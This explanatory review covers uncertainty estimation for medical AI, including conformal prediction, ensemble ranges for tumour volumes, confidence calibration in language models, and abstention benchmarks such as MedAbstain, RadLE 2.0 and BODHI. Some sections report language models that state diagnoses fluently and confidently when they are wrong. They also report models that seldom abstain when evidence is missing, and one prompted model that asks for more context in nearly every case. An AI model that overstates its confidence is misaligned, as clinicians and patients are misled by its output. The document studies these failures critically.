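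An uncertainty map that looks plausible still has to be checked against the model's actual errors. Outlines are usually scored with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes; 1 is a perfect match. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* used Monte Carlo dropout on MRI scans of men with prostate cancer, classed pixels as certain or uncertain by their entropy, and found a significantly higher Dice score among the certain pixels. A map could do well on this test by marking almost everything as uncertain, so a fair score also has to count how many correct pixels it marks as uncertain. The organisers of BraTS, an annual competition in outlining brain tumours, introduced a common measure for such comparisons in 2020, according to *A review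 of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI*. The review also describes a network that McKinley and colleagues trained to estimate the probability that its own label for each voxel was wrong.

Guennoun and colleagues also used the uncertainty about each voxel to calculate a range for the tumour's volume. For every voxel, the software drew 1,000 probabilities from the five networks' distributions. The lower limit is the total volume of the voxels for which at least 97.5% of the draws exceed 0.5, and the upper limit is the total volume of those for which at least 2.5% do. Because these 95% limits apply to single voxels rather than the whole volume, only a test can show whether the range contains the true volume 95% of the time.

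| Method | Ranges containing the true volume, original hospital | Same, outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Five evidential networks of different designs | 93% | 73% |
| Five evidential networks of one design | 87% | 61% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66–72% | 18–21% |

The difference between 93% and 87% is only about four of the 68 scans. The ranking was the same among 353 patients at the outside hospital, which is better evidence that different designs help, probably because they fail on different scans. The comparison includes no ordinary ensemble, so it cannot show how much the evidential method itself contributes.

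The width of dropout's ranges tracked the error in volume at least as well as the width of the ensembles' ranges did, but dropout's ranges were far too narrow. This is the difference between discrimination and calibration. The outside hospital provides another example, because the median Dice score there was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the ranges missed the true volume much more often, possibly in part because software had removed the skull from the outside scans. A doctor there who treated every volume outside the previous range as real growth would raise too many false alarms.

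### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses has to divide its probability among them. If the list contains only two brain tumours and the slide shows a third, the two probabilities still add up to 1, and one of them may be very high. Software therefore needs to check separately whether the input resembles the training data.

In 2025, a team led by Harvard Medical School presented PICTURE, an AI system that distinguishes glioblastoma from similar-looking cancers during surgery. While surgeons operate on the brain, pathologists freeze a piece of the tumour and examine it under a microscope within about 15 minutes. Glioblastoma and primary central nervous system lymphoma can look alike on these slides, but surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma as possible, whereas lymphoma calls for radiation and chemotherapy. Pesheva reports in *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma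 From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery* that the first diagnosis changes on later examination in about one in 20 cases.

The team evaluated PICTURE on 2,141 slides, including tests at five hospitals in four countries. It distinguished the two tumours correctly more than 98% of the time. It also identified samples from 67 types of cancer that were neither gliomas (the family that includes glioblastoma) nor lymphomas, and it flagged tumours absent from its training for human review. There are more than 100 types of brain tumour, many of them rare, so any training set is unlikely to contain enough examples of each.

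Pesheva does not report what share of unfamiliar tumours the alarm catches or what share of ordinary ones it flags needlessly, and both figures are needed to judge the alarm. Most of the samples came from white patients, so the accuracy in other populations is less certain.

Ensembles and dropout can also flag unfamiliar scans, because model uncertainty should rise on unusual inputs. In the prostate radiotherapy study, the average mutual information of a scan separated familiar from unfamiliar scans without error. The study proposes using this average to set aside unfamiliar scans first, then using the map to find likely errors on the rest. This result is encouraging, but it depends on how much the unfamiliar scans differ from the familiar ones. A scan showing a rare tumour in the usual place is harder to recognise as unfamiliar than a scan of a different body part.

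Similar past cases can also show how far to trust a prediction. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) finds the 50 past images closest to a new one, as measured by the model's internal features, and counts how many the model classified correctly. If it was right on 20 of the 50, there is little reason to trust a high score for the new image.

### Split conformal prediction

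Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen average rate. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed the framework. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, because it measures how the model has performed on cases with known answers.

The common version, split conformal prediction, starts by setting aside some of these cases. Suppose a hospital keeps 99 biopsies that the model did not train on and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each biopsy, it calculates a nonconformity score, which is high when the true diagnosis fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is

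score = 1 − probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.

If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05, and if it gave a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

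Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.65. For a new biopsy, the software scores every diagnosis on its list and keeps those with a score of 0.65 or less, so the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35.

The new biopsy's score, calculated for its true diagnosis, can be ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new biopsy comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true diagnosis is in the set if the score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This is true for 90 of the 100 ranks, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the old and new cases arrived carries no information (*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting*, 2026).

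Here are three breast biopsies with four possible diagnoses. (Atypical hyperplasia is an abnormal overgrowth of cells that is not cancer. Carcinoma in situ is cancer that has not spread beyond the duct or gland where it began.)

| | Benign | Atypical hyperplasia | Carcinoma in situ | Invasive cancer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Benign |
| Biopsy 2 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.08 | Atypical hyperplasia, carcinoma in situ |
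| Biopsy 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Empty |

The diagnosis for biopsy 1 is clear. For biopsy 2, the software cannot distinguish between two neighbouring diagnoses, but it rules out invasive cancer, which is useful to the pathologist. No diagnosis for biopsy 3 reaches the 0.35 threshold, so its set of possible diagnoses is empty.

An empty set means that every diagnosis fits the model's output worse than the true diagnosis did in at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases. It is easy to misread as high confidence, because that is what a small set usually means. The tissue may be unlike anything in the training data or just very ambiguous. An empty set never contains the true diagnosis, so it always counts towards the 10% of errors. The hospital can avoid empty sets by always including the most probable diagnosis, which never lowers coverage.

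The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue with nine tissue types, using calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images. Average coverage exceeded 90%, as guaranteed, but with small calibration sets, 19% of the draws gave coverage below 85%. In theory, that share is about 6% with 99 cases. A hospital draws only one calibration set and cannot tell from the guarantee whether that set gives coverage well below 90%.

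Part of the problem is that split conformal prediction reserves some labelled cases for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all of them for both training and calibration, which gives more stable coverage when labelled cases are few, but its original form requires retraining the model for each new patient. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) presents work on making this method practical for images.

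### Coverage for each diagnosis

An average over patients can hide serious failures. Suppose a model examines 1,000 biopsies, of which 900 are benign and 100 are cancer. If its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the benign cases (855) and 45% of the cancers (45), they contain it for 900 of the 1,000 biopsies. The model then achieves the promised 90% overall, even though its sets omit cancer for 55 of the 100 cancers.

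The same pattern appears in real data, though less starkly. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and calibrated the prediction sets on 500 images. Overall coverage was on target, but it was too high for ordinary moles, the most common class, and too low for every other class, including melanoma. Moles dominate the calibration set, so they largely determine the threshold.

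Class-wise (or Mondrian) conformal prediction fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis. The software compares a new biopsy only with the cancer cases in the calibration data when deciding whether to include "cancer" in the prediction set, and only with the benign cases when deciding whether to include "benign". Each diagnosis then has its own 90% guarantee.

The drawback of separate thresholds is larger sets. Suppose the model tends to give cancers low probabilities, so that the threshold score is 0.85 for cancer and 0.20 for benign tissue. "Cancer" then enters the set at a probability of 0.15, and "benign" only at 0.80. A biopsy with 0.82 for benign and 0.18 for cancer gets both labels, whereas the single threshold of 0.65 would have given it only "benign". To cover 90 of the 100 cancers instead of 45, the software also has to add "cancer" to the set of every benign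 biopsy that looks equally suspicious.

Class-wise thresholds also need enough calibration cases of each diagnosis. For n cases and an error rate α, the rank (n + 1) × (1 − α) must not exceed n, so a 10% error rate requires at least nine cases per class, a 1% rate 99 and a 0.1% rate 999. With fewer cases, the guarantee holds only if every prediction set includes that diagnosis. The same method works for groups of patients, and the fatty liver paper cites a study by Lu and colleagues that maintained coverage across demographic groups in skin images. But each combination of group and diagnosis needs its own calibration cases, and Mehrtens and colleagues question whether a hospital with that many labelled images should use them to improve the model instead.

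*Audited Conformal Prediction* presents variants of conformal prediction that aim to give larger prediction sets to cases where the model is less reliable. On everyday photographs, 10% of them from outside the original domain, the standard method reached its target of 90% average coverage, but its sets too rarely included the correct label for images whose 50 nearest neighbours the model had often misclassified. The new variants covered more of these images without making the sets larger on average. On lymph node slides from several hospitals, they gave unreliable cases larger sets than reliable ones.

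### A test on prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of conformal prediction in cancer pathology, reported in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained an ensemble on 6,951 prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and calibrated class-wise prediction sets on 837 others. They then tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, accepting an error rate of 0.1%.

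| | Model alone | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single answer | 780 | 618 |
| Wrong | 14 | 1 |
| Both "benign" and "cancer" | – | 175 |

The errors fell from 14 to 1 because the software no longer gave a single answer for 175 biopsies (22%), which a pathologist would have to examine. Avoiding about 13 errors may well justify 175 human readings, but the study did not test the method with pathologists. In its estimate for the combined system, the study assumed that an expert would diagnose the flagged biopsies correctly.

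The stated error rate of 0.1% is more precise than the calibration set allows. A guarantee at that level needs 999 cases of each class, but Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. If the prediction leaves out "cancer" only when a biopsy looks less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers, the expected error rate among cancers is 1 in 367, or nearly 0.3%. The test result of one error among 354 cancers is consistent with this rate.

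The same software gave less definite answers when grading cancers. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grades by how abnormal the glands look, and they often disagree. Judged against one expert's grades, the model alone was wrong for a third of the 354 cancers. With an accepted error rate of 20%, 37% of the cancers got a correct single grade and 43% got a set of several grades. On another 87 biopsies, which 23 specialists had graded independently, the sets produced at the same error rate contained 83% of the specialists' votes. These sets usually spanned two grades, so their width roughly matched the specialists' disagreement.

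The most useful result concerned 179 biopsies with rare or deceptive tissue, such as benign growths that look like cancer. The model alone misclassified 44 of them (25%). With conformal prediction it made 3 errors, and 143 biopsies (80%) got both labels. None of the benign look-alikes received a correct single label, so practically all of them were left to people, as they should be. Conformal prediction produced no empty sets, which are supposed to mark unfamiliar tissue. With two diagnoses and such a strict error rate, almost any label is plausible enough to be included, so unfamiliar tissue gets both labels instead.

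Mehrtens and colleagues object to treating sets with one diagnosis as trustworthy answers, as they say the prostate study and others do, because conformal prediction does not control how often such answers are right. For example, a test with two possible diagnoses could have 90% coverage in each of two hospitals. In the first, 80% of patients might get only the correct diagnosis, 10% only the wrong one and 10% both. In the second, 90% might get both and 10% only the wrong one, so every one-diagnosis answer there would be wrong.

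Class-wise sets limit the share of cancers that the software labels as only benign, which matters in cancer diagnosis because these are missed cancers. The objection is still right about the answers a clinician sees, because the sets do not limit the share of "benign" answers that are wrong. If one of 100 cancers is labelled only benign, and only ten benign biopsies get the same label, one in eleven of those answers is wrong. To control this figure, a hospital needs a different method, with a threshold chosen for the accuracy of the accepted answers.

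The objection also points to a weakness of sets in yes-or-no questions. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged seven skin conditions into two classes, benign and malignant, most of the sets contained both and so did not help a doctor choose a treatment.

### New clinics, scanners and case mixes

The counting argument fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated on lymph node images from three clinics, where coverage was on target, but it fell below target on images from two other clinics. Olsson and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 449 prostate slides on two machines. When they trained the model on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other, errors exceeded the accepted rate at every level they tried. Prediction sets for slides from two outside laboratories also failed.

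A change in prevalence alone can make average coverage miss its target. In the example with 95% coverage for benign cases and 45% for cancers, average coverage would be 75% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%) at a clinic where 40% of biopsies are cancer. Mehrtens and colleagues found such a failure when they changed the mix of classes but not the images. Class-wise sets avoid this failure because each threshold depends only on cases with one diagnosis. If coverage is 90% for each class, the average is 90% at any prevalence, as long as cancers and benign tissue look the same at the clinic as in the calibration data.

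Differences between laboratories still affect newer models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models, including foundation models (large networks that developers train on very many slides before adapting them to a task), on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. The foundation models were more robust than an older network, but even the best lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, and differences between scanners were a dominant cause. Adding a few outside slides to the final classifier's training data recovered much of the loss. The same differences between laboratories made prediction sets fail in the prostate study, although a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that they would fail here.

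Conformal prediction can at least help to detect the change. If the old calibration still holds, the error rate should match the accepted rate at every level, and a statistical test can check this by comparing the distributions. Olsson and colleagues estimated that this test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two outside laboratories. These numbers are small, but the shifts were large, and a gradual drift would take longer to detect.

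Recalibrating on local cases can restore coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues did this at the new clinics with 1,000 labelled images from them. However, these images were small patches from a dataset of only 50 slides, so many of the calibration and test patches must have come from the same slides. Coverage could be lower for patches from a new patient.

The method can also widen ranges that are too narrow, such as those for meningioma volumes at the outside hospital. Staff would outline the tumours of 99 local patients by hand and record how far, as a multiple of its width, each range must stretch to reach the true volume. If all future ranges are stretched by the 95th smallest multiple, 95% of them will contain the true volume on average. Each scan should come from a different patient, because repeated scans of one tumour are not exchangeable with a scan of somebody else's.

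## Expressing uncertainty in language models that diagnose

Ensembles and conformal prediction are easiest to apply to a model that chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses and gives each one a probability. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates probabilities for the next token rather than for the diagnosis.

A language model may write "The findings are consistent with pneumonia" because the phrase is common in medical writing, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Its prose is equally fluent for rare and common diseases, so the reader gets none of the hesitation a doubtful colleague might show. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes this to the way developers train these models. If the training takes no account of truth, the model learns to assert as much as a conversation allows, however little evidence there is.

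### Token probabilities

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. However, they can understate the model's confidence, because one diagnosis has many wordings. Suppose a model would answer "pulmonary embolism" with probability 0.4, "PE" with 0.3 and "a blood clot in the lung" with 0.3. These all mean the same thing, so the model gives the diagnosis a probability of 1, but the phrase it writes has a probability of at most 0.4.

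This problem disappears in multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from 1,007 medical licensing questions and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private question bank. They used the probabilities of the letters to form conformal prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. When GPT-4o answered the AMBOSS questions directly, it was right 67% of the time, and its sets contained three options on average. When prompted to reason step by step first, it was just as accurate, but its sets grew to an average of 5.7 options, apparently every option available.

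This probably happens because a model that has just argued for an answer puts nearly all its probability on that letter. If the model is wrong a third of the time, the correct letter has a probability near zero in a third of the calibration cases, so a threshold low enough to include the correct letter in 90% of cases also includes every other letter. The software may also have misread some answers, since the accuracy of the smallest OpenAI model fell from 45% to 21% with the same change of prompt.

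Hospitals also depend on the vendor for access to these numbers. OpenAI does not expose token probabilities for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave those out. Even where the numbers are available, they become less reliable after developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, according to earlier work that Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) cite in *Just how sure are you?*

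### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, needs only one run and gives a number that a clinician can read. But the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right.

Senoglu and colleagues tested models' stated confidence on three sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. One of them, Google's small medical model MedGemma-4B, answered 71% of questions correctly on the easiest set and 24% on the hardest. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration errors imply that its average stated confidence was between 85% and 90% on all three sets.

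The team then trained the model to state its confidence more accurately. The model answered each training question ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence. The team repeated this with a black image in place of the scan, and with new wrong options. The training penalised the model if its confidence fell less than its accuracy when the scan was missing, so that it would not state high confidence in a guess based on the wording of the question.

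| Question set | Accuracy before training | Calibration error, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (also used for training) | 71% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 24% | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On the hardest set, training greatly lowered the model's stated confidence overall, but the confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The other methods compared had the same problem. The stated confidence of such a model could show a clinician that it is weak on a whole type of question, but not which cases need a second look.

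On the easiest set, the training greatly improved the ranking but made calibration slightly worse, probably because one part of the method pulls stated confidence towards 50%. The AUC of 0.93 is the most favourable of the three because the training questions came from the same collection as this set.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy is a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The software groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model, and calculates

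H = −Σ p_k × log₂(p_k),

where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a model diagnoses each of two patients ten times. For the first, it writes "pulmonary embolism" four times, "PE" three times and "a blood clot in the lung" three times. For the second, it writes "pulmonary embolism" four times, "pneumonia" three times and "heart failure" three times. Both sets of answers have an entropy of 1.57 bits when each wording counts as a separate answer. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the first set's entropy to 0 but leaves the second's at 1.57, so only the second patient's diagnosis is in doubt.

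Generating ten answers takes about ten times the computation of generating one, and grouping them adds more. Grouping also requires deciding which answers count as the same diagnosis. "Heart failure" and "heart failure with a stiff left ventricle" may belong together when a doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient, but not when the doctor is choosing a drug.

A more serious weakness is that repetition reveals only errors that vary between answers. A model that has learned a false rule may give the same wrong diagnosis ten times, with an entropy of 0. Ensembles share this weakness, but their networks at least have different weights.

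Senoglu and colleagues tested two methods that, like semantic entropy, rely on repeated answers, but they did not test semantic entropy itself. SteerConf asks for confidence under prompts with different degrees of caution and combines the results. It reduced MedGemma's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.28. Top-K sampling, which averages the confidence attached to several answers, increased the error to 0.55.

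### ConfiDx and missing evidence

A doctor cannot tell from a confidence score what to do about a model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a family of models from the University of Minnesota and its partners. The models are meant to identify when a patient's notes do not meet the official criteria for a diagnosis and what evidence is missing.

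The team collected the criteria for 18 heart, liver and hormonal diseases and marked the matching evidence in real hospital notes. Language models did most of the marking. To create uncertain cases, the team then deleted some of the evidence from half the notes, and experts checked that the diagnosis had not changed. The team trained four open models with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 17,057 of these notes, which came from a Boston hospital's database, MIMIC-IV.

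In one example, the notes described acute liver failure but did not rule out earlier cirrhosis, although the criteria require ruling it out. The untrained version of one model diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and rated the evidence as sufficient. The trained version diagnosed acute liver failure and identified the missing information as the patient's cirrhosis history.

On 4,874 test notes, the best untrained model flagged 5.7% of the incomplete ones, while the trained models flagged 59% to 66%. Their detection rate fell to an average of 47% for six diseases absent from the training data, and to 50% at a hospital in Minnesota. The trained models correctly explained what was missing in only 21% to 25% of cases, compared with about 2% before training. This is the weakest result, because a doctor would use the explanation to decide which test to order.

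The figures for the best model imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of complete notes and that about 77% of its warnings were right. The 77% depends on the test set, in which half of the notes were incomplete by design. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of American primary care in which 13.6% of consultations lacked clinical information. If the same share of notes were incomplete, only about one warning in three would be right.

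Deleting text also imitates clinical doubt imperfectly. A real patient may have a borderline laboratory value or two findings that point to different diseases, and a doctor may leave a normal finding out of the notes because it seems obvious. The method cannot cover diseases that lack clear criteria, and the team excluded them.

The comparison with commercial models is weaker evidence. On 20 published case reports, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of cases. The ConfiDx models did so in 80% to 90%. The weakest ConfiDx model was correct on only three more reports than the best commercial model. All five commercial models date from 2024 or early 2025.

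### CURA and risk estimates from clinical notes

CURA, a method from Washington University in St. Louis, applies to language models that read a clinical note and return the probability of one outcome instead of writing an answer. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to predict five outcomes, including death within seven days of discharge. The data covered about 323,000 hospital stays for two outcomes and 142,000 for the other three.

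The researchers first trained a small clinical language model on the notes and outcomes, then fixed its weights. The model converts each note into a list of numbers, and similar notes get similar numbers. Each of 32 small networks estimates the risk from these numbers, and the software averages the estimates. CURA adds two penalties to the training of these small networks. One is large when the average estimate is close to 0 or 1 but wrong. The other pulls each patient's estimate towards the proportion who had the outcome among the 100 or 200 most similar patients.

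The pull towards similar patients amounts to replacing the recorded outcome y (1 or 0) with the target

t = (y + w × q) / (1 + w),

where q is the share of similar patients who had the outcome and w is a weight. In the main experiments w never exceeds 0.01. For a patient who survived but resembles a group in which 20% died, the target rises only from 0 to 0.0014.

Wang and colleagues compared CURA with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and the same small networks trained without the two penalties. The table gives the Brier scores for BioGPT, one of their three language models. The last column, p × (1 − p), is the score for giving every patient the average risk.

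| Outcome | Frequency | Standard | Ensemble | Dropout | CURA | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
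| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA had the lowest error of the four methods on every outcome and ranked patients slightly better too. But giving every patient the same risk would have produced even lower error on all five outcomes. This is probably partly because the training gives extra weight to rare outcomes, which makes the estimated risks too high. Logistic recalibration, which the study did not include in the comparison, can correct this. It includes giving everyone the same risk as a special case (a slope of 0), so with this many patients it should do at least about as well as that.

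*Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, Miller's account for the university, presents low-uncertainty predictions as a safer pool for automatic triage and the others as cases for a clinician. However, CURA measures uncertainty as the entropy of the estimated risk. For patients whose estimated risk is below 50%, entropy rises with risk, so sorting them by uncertainty gives the same order as sorting them by risk. Wang and colleagues found that patients with uncertain predictions had the outcome more often, but any model that ranks patients well would show this pattern.

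### The BODHI framework

BODHI adds steps around an existing language model instead of retraining it. According to Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, the letters stand for bridging, open, discerning, humble and inquiring.

The process starts with the Epistemic Virtue Score, by Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne, which checks whether the model's confidence suits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. When the confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses and requests a test or part of the patient's history that could settle the matter, or recommends a specialist. MIT News describes the score but gives no formula. If the score relies on the confidence the model states, it will have the same flaws as that confidence.

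The response also depends on how complex the case is. The *BODHI Framework* website shows a grid with four responses. When confidence is high, the system proceeds and monitors the result in a routine case, but keeps alternative diagnoses in view in a complex one. When confidence is low, it asks questions and reviews the case, and if the stakes are also high, it escalates to a human expert. A full rule for when to answer, ask or defer would also need to include the drawbacks of each choice, which the grid leaves out.

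In *When humility becomes code*, an opinion column in The Korea Times, Choi (2026) reports that the team tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 clinical cases. GPT-4o-mini never asked for more context without BODHI and paused in 735 cases with it. The project's website does not give this figure for GPT-4o-mini, but it reports preliminary results for GPT-4.1-mini on HealthBench Hard, a benchmark of difficult health conversations. With BODHI, the share of cases in which this model sought context rose from 7.8% to 97.3%.

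Neither figure shows that pausing improved decisions. A model that asks for more information in 97% of cases gives a doctor almost no indication of which cases are doubtful. According to the website, the model should nearly always ask in these cases, but if so, the test contains too few clear-cut cases to reveal needless questions. The website also reports a gain of 16.6 percentage points in overall clinical quality, which is more encouraging, although a score that credits seeking context will rise when the model is prompted to seek it.

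Choi also reports that both models lost about 12 percentage points on communication quality, which the researchers attributed to a benchmark that gives higher scores to polished, confident statements. A better test would supply the information the model requested and compare the final diagnoses with and without BODHI. It would also count the questions that changed nothing, because each one may mean another blood test or a longer wait for the patient.

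### Whether software can be humble

Choi objects to the word "humble". People can learn to act humbly in a particular situation, for example by saying they may be wrong, and a prompt can make a chatbot do the same. But lasting humility is a character trait, which software cannot have because it has no self. *The Polite Liar* also connects humility with recognising one's own limits, but its remedy does not depend on character. It proposes that developers reward calibrated uncertainty, refusal when evidence is missing, and clear references to sources.

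Celi's idea of AI as a coach offers another reply, since a coach can encourage a virtue without having it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also want humility and curiosity to guide both clinicians and machines. A question such as "Which finding would rule this out?" can make a doctor reconsider a diagnosis, whether or not the software understands it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) supports the broader idea that conversation with an AI system can change how willing people are to doubt their own beliefs. It draws on Socratic questioning, which leads people to examine their assumptions. However, greater general humility does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses.

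A language model can produce cautious phrases as easily as confident ones, so "I'm not sure" may only be a matter of style. The phrase is informative if the model's answers are wrong more often with it than without it.

### Tests of abstention

MedAbstain tests whether models withhold answers when they should. Machcha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the most informative fact in each question, and added "abstain" to the options. On the AMBOSS questions, with direct answers and no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% when the fact was missing, but it never abstained, and neither did GPT-4o. This was partly because the prompt stated that one option was correct and instructed the models to make their best effort to select it.

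Some models abstained often but not selectively. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained on 45% of the questions with a missing fact and on 37% of the complete ones. Step-by-step reasoning and larger models helped little.

Human reviewers also examined a small sample of answers from Qwen models. They judged that abstention was right for 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. However, the models abstained less often when they should have (13%) than when they should not have (18%), so this sample gives no sign that they abstained for the right reasons.

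RadLE 2.0, which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026, makes abstention part of the score. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 radiology cases. They rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". As The Decoder explains in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

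For comparison, answering all 200 cases with full confidence would score 758 points if 69% of the answers were right, and would match the radiologists' score if about 75% were. The best model therefore trailed the radiologists, but not by a huge margin. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

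RadLE's scoring rule mainly rewards a model for identifying cases where its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. It does not reward calibration in the strict sense. If the loss for a wrong answer equals the gain for a right one at every level of confidence, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best to report full confidence. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points with 10 points at stake, but only 1 point with 5 at stake. Under the Brier score, it would do best to report 60%. RadLE's rule also makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is a low threshold for an unsupervised diagnosis.

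The ranking covers only the models available in mid-2026, and the CRASH Lab plans to add more and has announced a full paper. Accuracy has risen quickly since the first version of the test in September 2025, when the best model diagnosed about 30% of cases correctly and radiologists 83%. Progress in abstention has been less even. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases to a human, and Meta had recently cut the model's rate of false statements nearly in half by making it decline more questions. Grok 4.5 makes more false statements than its predecessor, despite its broader knowledge.

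## Rules for handing a case to a clinician

RadLE's scoring makes an answer worthwhile whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital has to choose its own cut-off, and the best one depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how well the clinician who receives the case would handle it.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow developed the standard rule for handing over a case, originally for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the rule that gives the fewest errors for a given share of rejected cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, in the loss-based form of the rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. In a hospital, abstaining means that a clinician reads the case, so the loss includes the clinician's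 time and the harm from the clinician's own errors.

Suppose every wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a handover has a loss of t. The best automatic answer is the most probable diagnosis, and its expected loss is 1 minus its probability. The software should therefore hand the case over when every diagnosis has a probability below 1 − t. Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection* gives the rule in this form. If t is 0.1, the software answers only when one diagnosis has a probability of at least 90%.

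In cancer screening the two kinds of error do not cost the same. Let M be the cost of a missed cancer, F the cost of a false alarm, h the cost of a human reading and p the probability of cancer. Clearing the woman automatically costs p × M on average, and recalling her costs (1 − p) × F. A handover is worthwhile when both exceed h, that is, when

h / M < p < 1 − h / F.

The table shows how the limits move. The costs are invented, and a false alarm always costs 1.

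| Missed cancer | Human reading | Clear automatically | Hand over | Recall automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 10% | 10–90% | above 90% |
| 20 | 0.1 | below 0.5% | 0.5–90% | above 90% |
| 20 | 0.05 plus the clinician's errors | below 0.6% | 0.6–18% | above 18% |

Raising the loss assigned to a missed cancer from 1 to 20 lowers the limit for automatic clearance from 10% to 0.5%. In the last row, the clinician misses 20% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy women, so h = 0.05 + 20 × 0.20 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p). The upper limit then falls from 90% to 18%. At a 50% risk, the expected loss is 0.5 for an automatic recall but about 2.1 for a human reading, because the clinician might clear a woman who has cancer. The 18% is probably too low for real clinics, since cancers with high scores are often obvious to people too.

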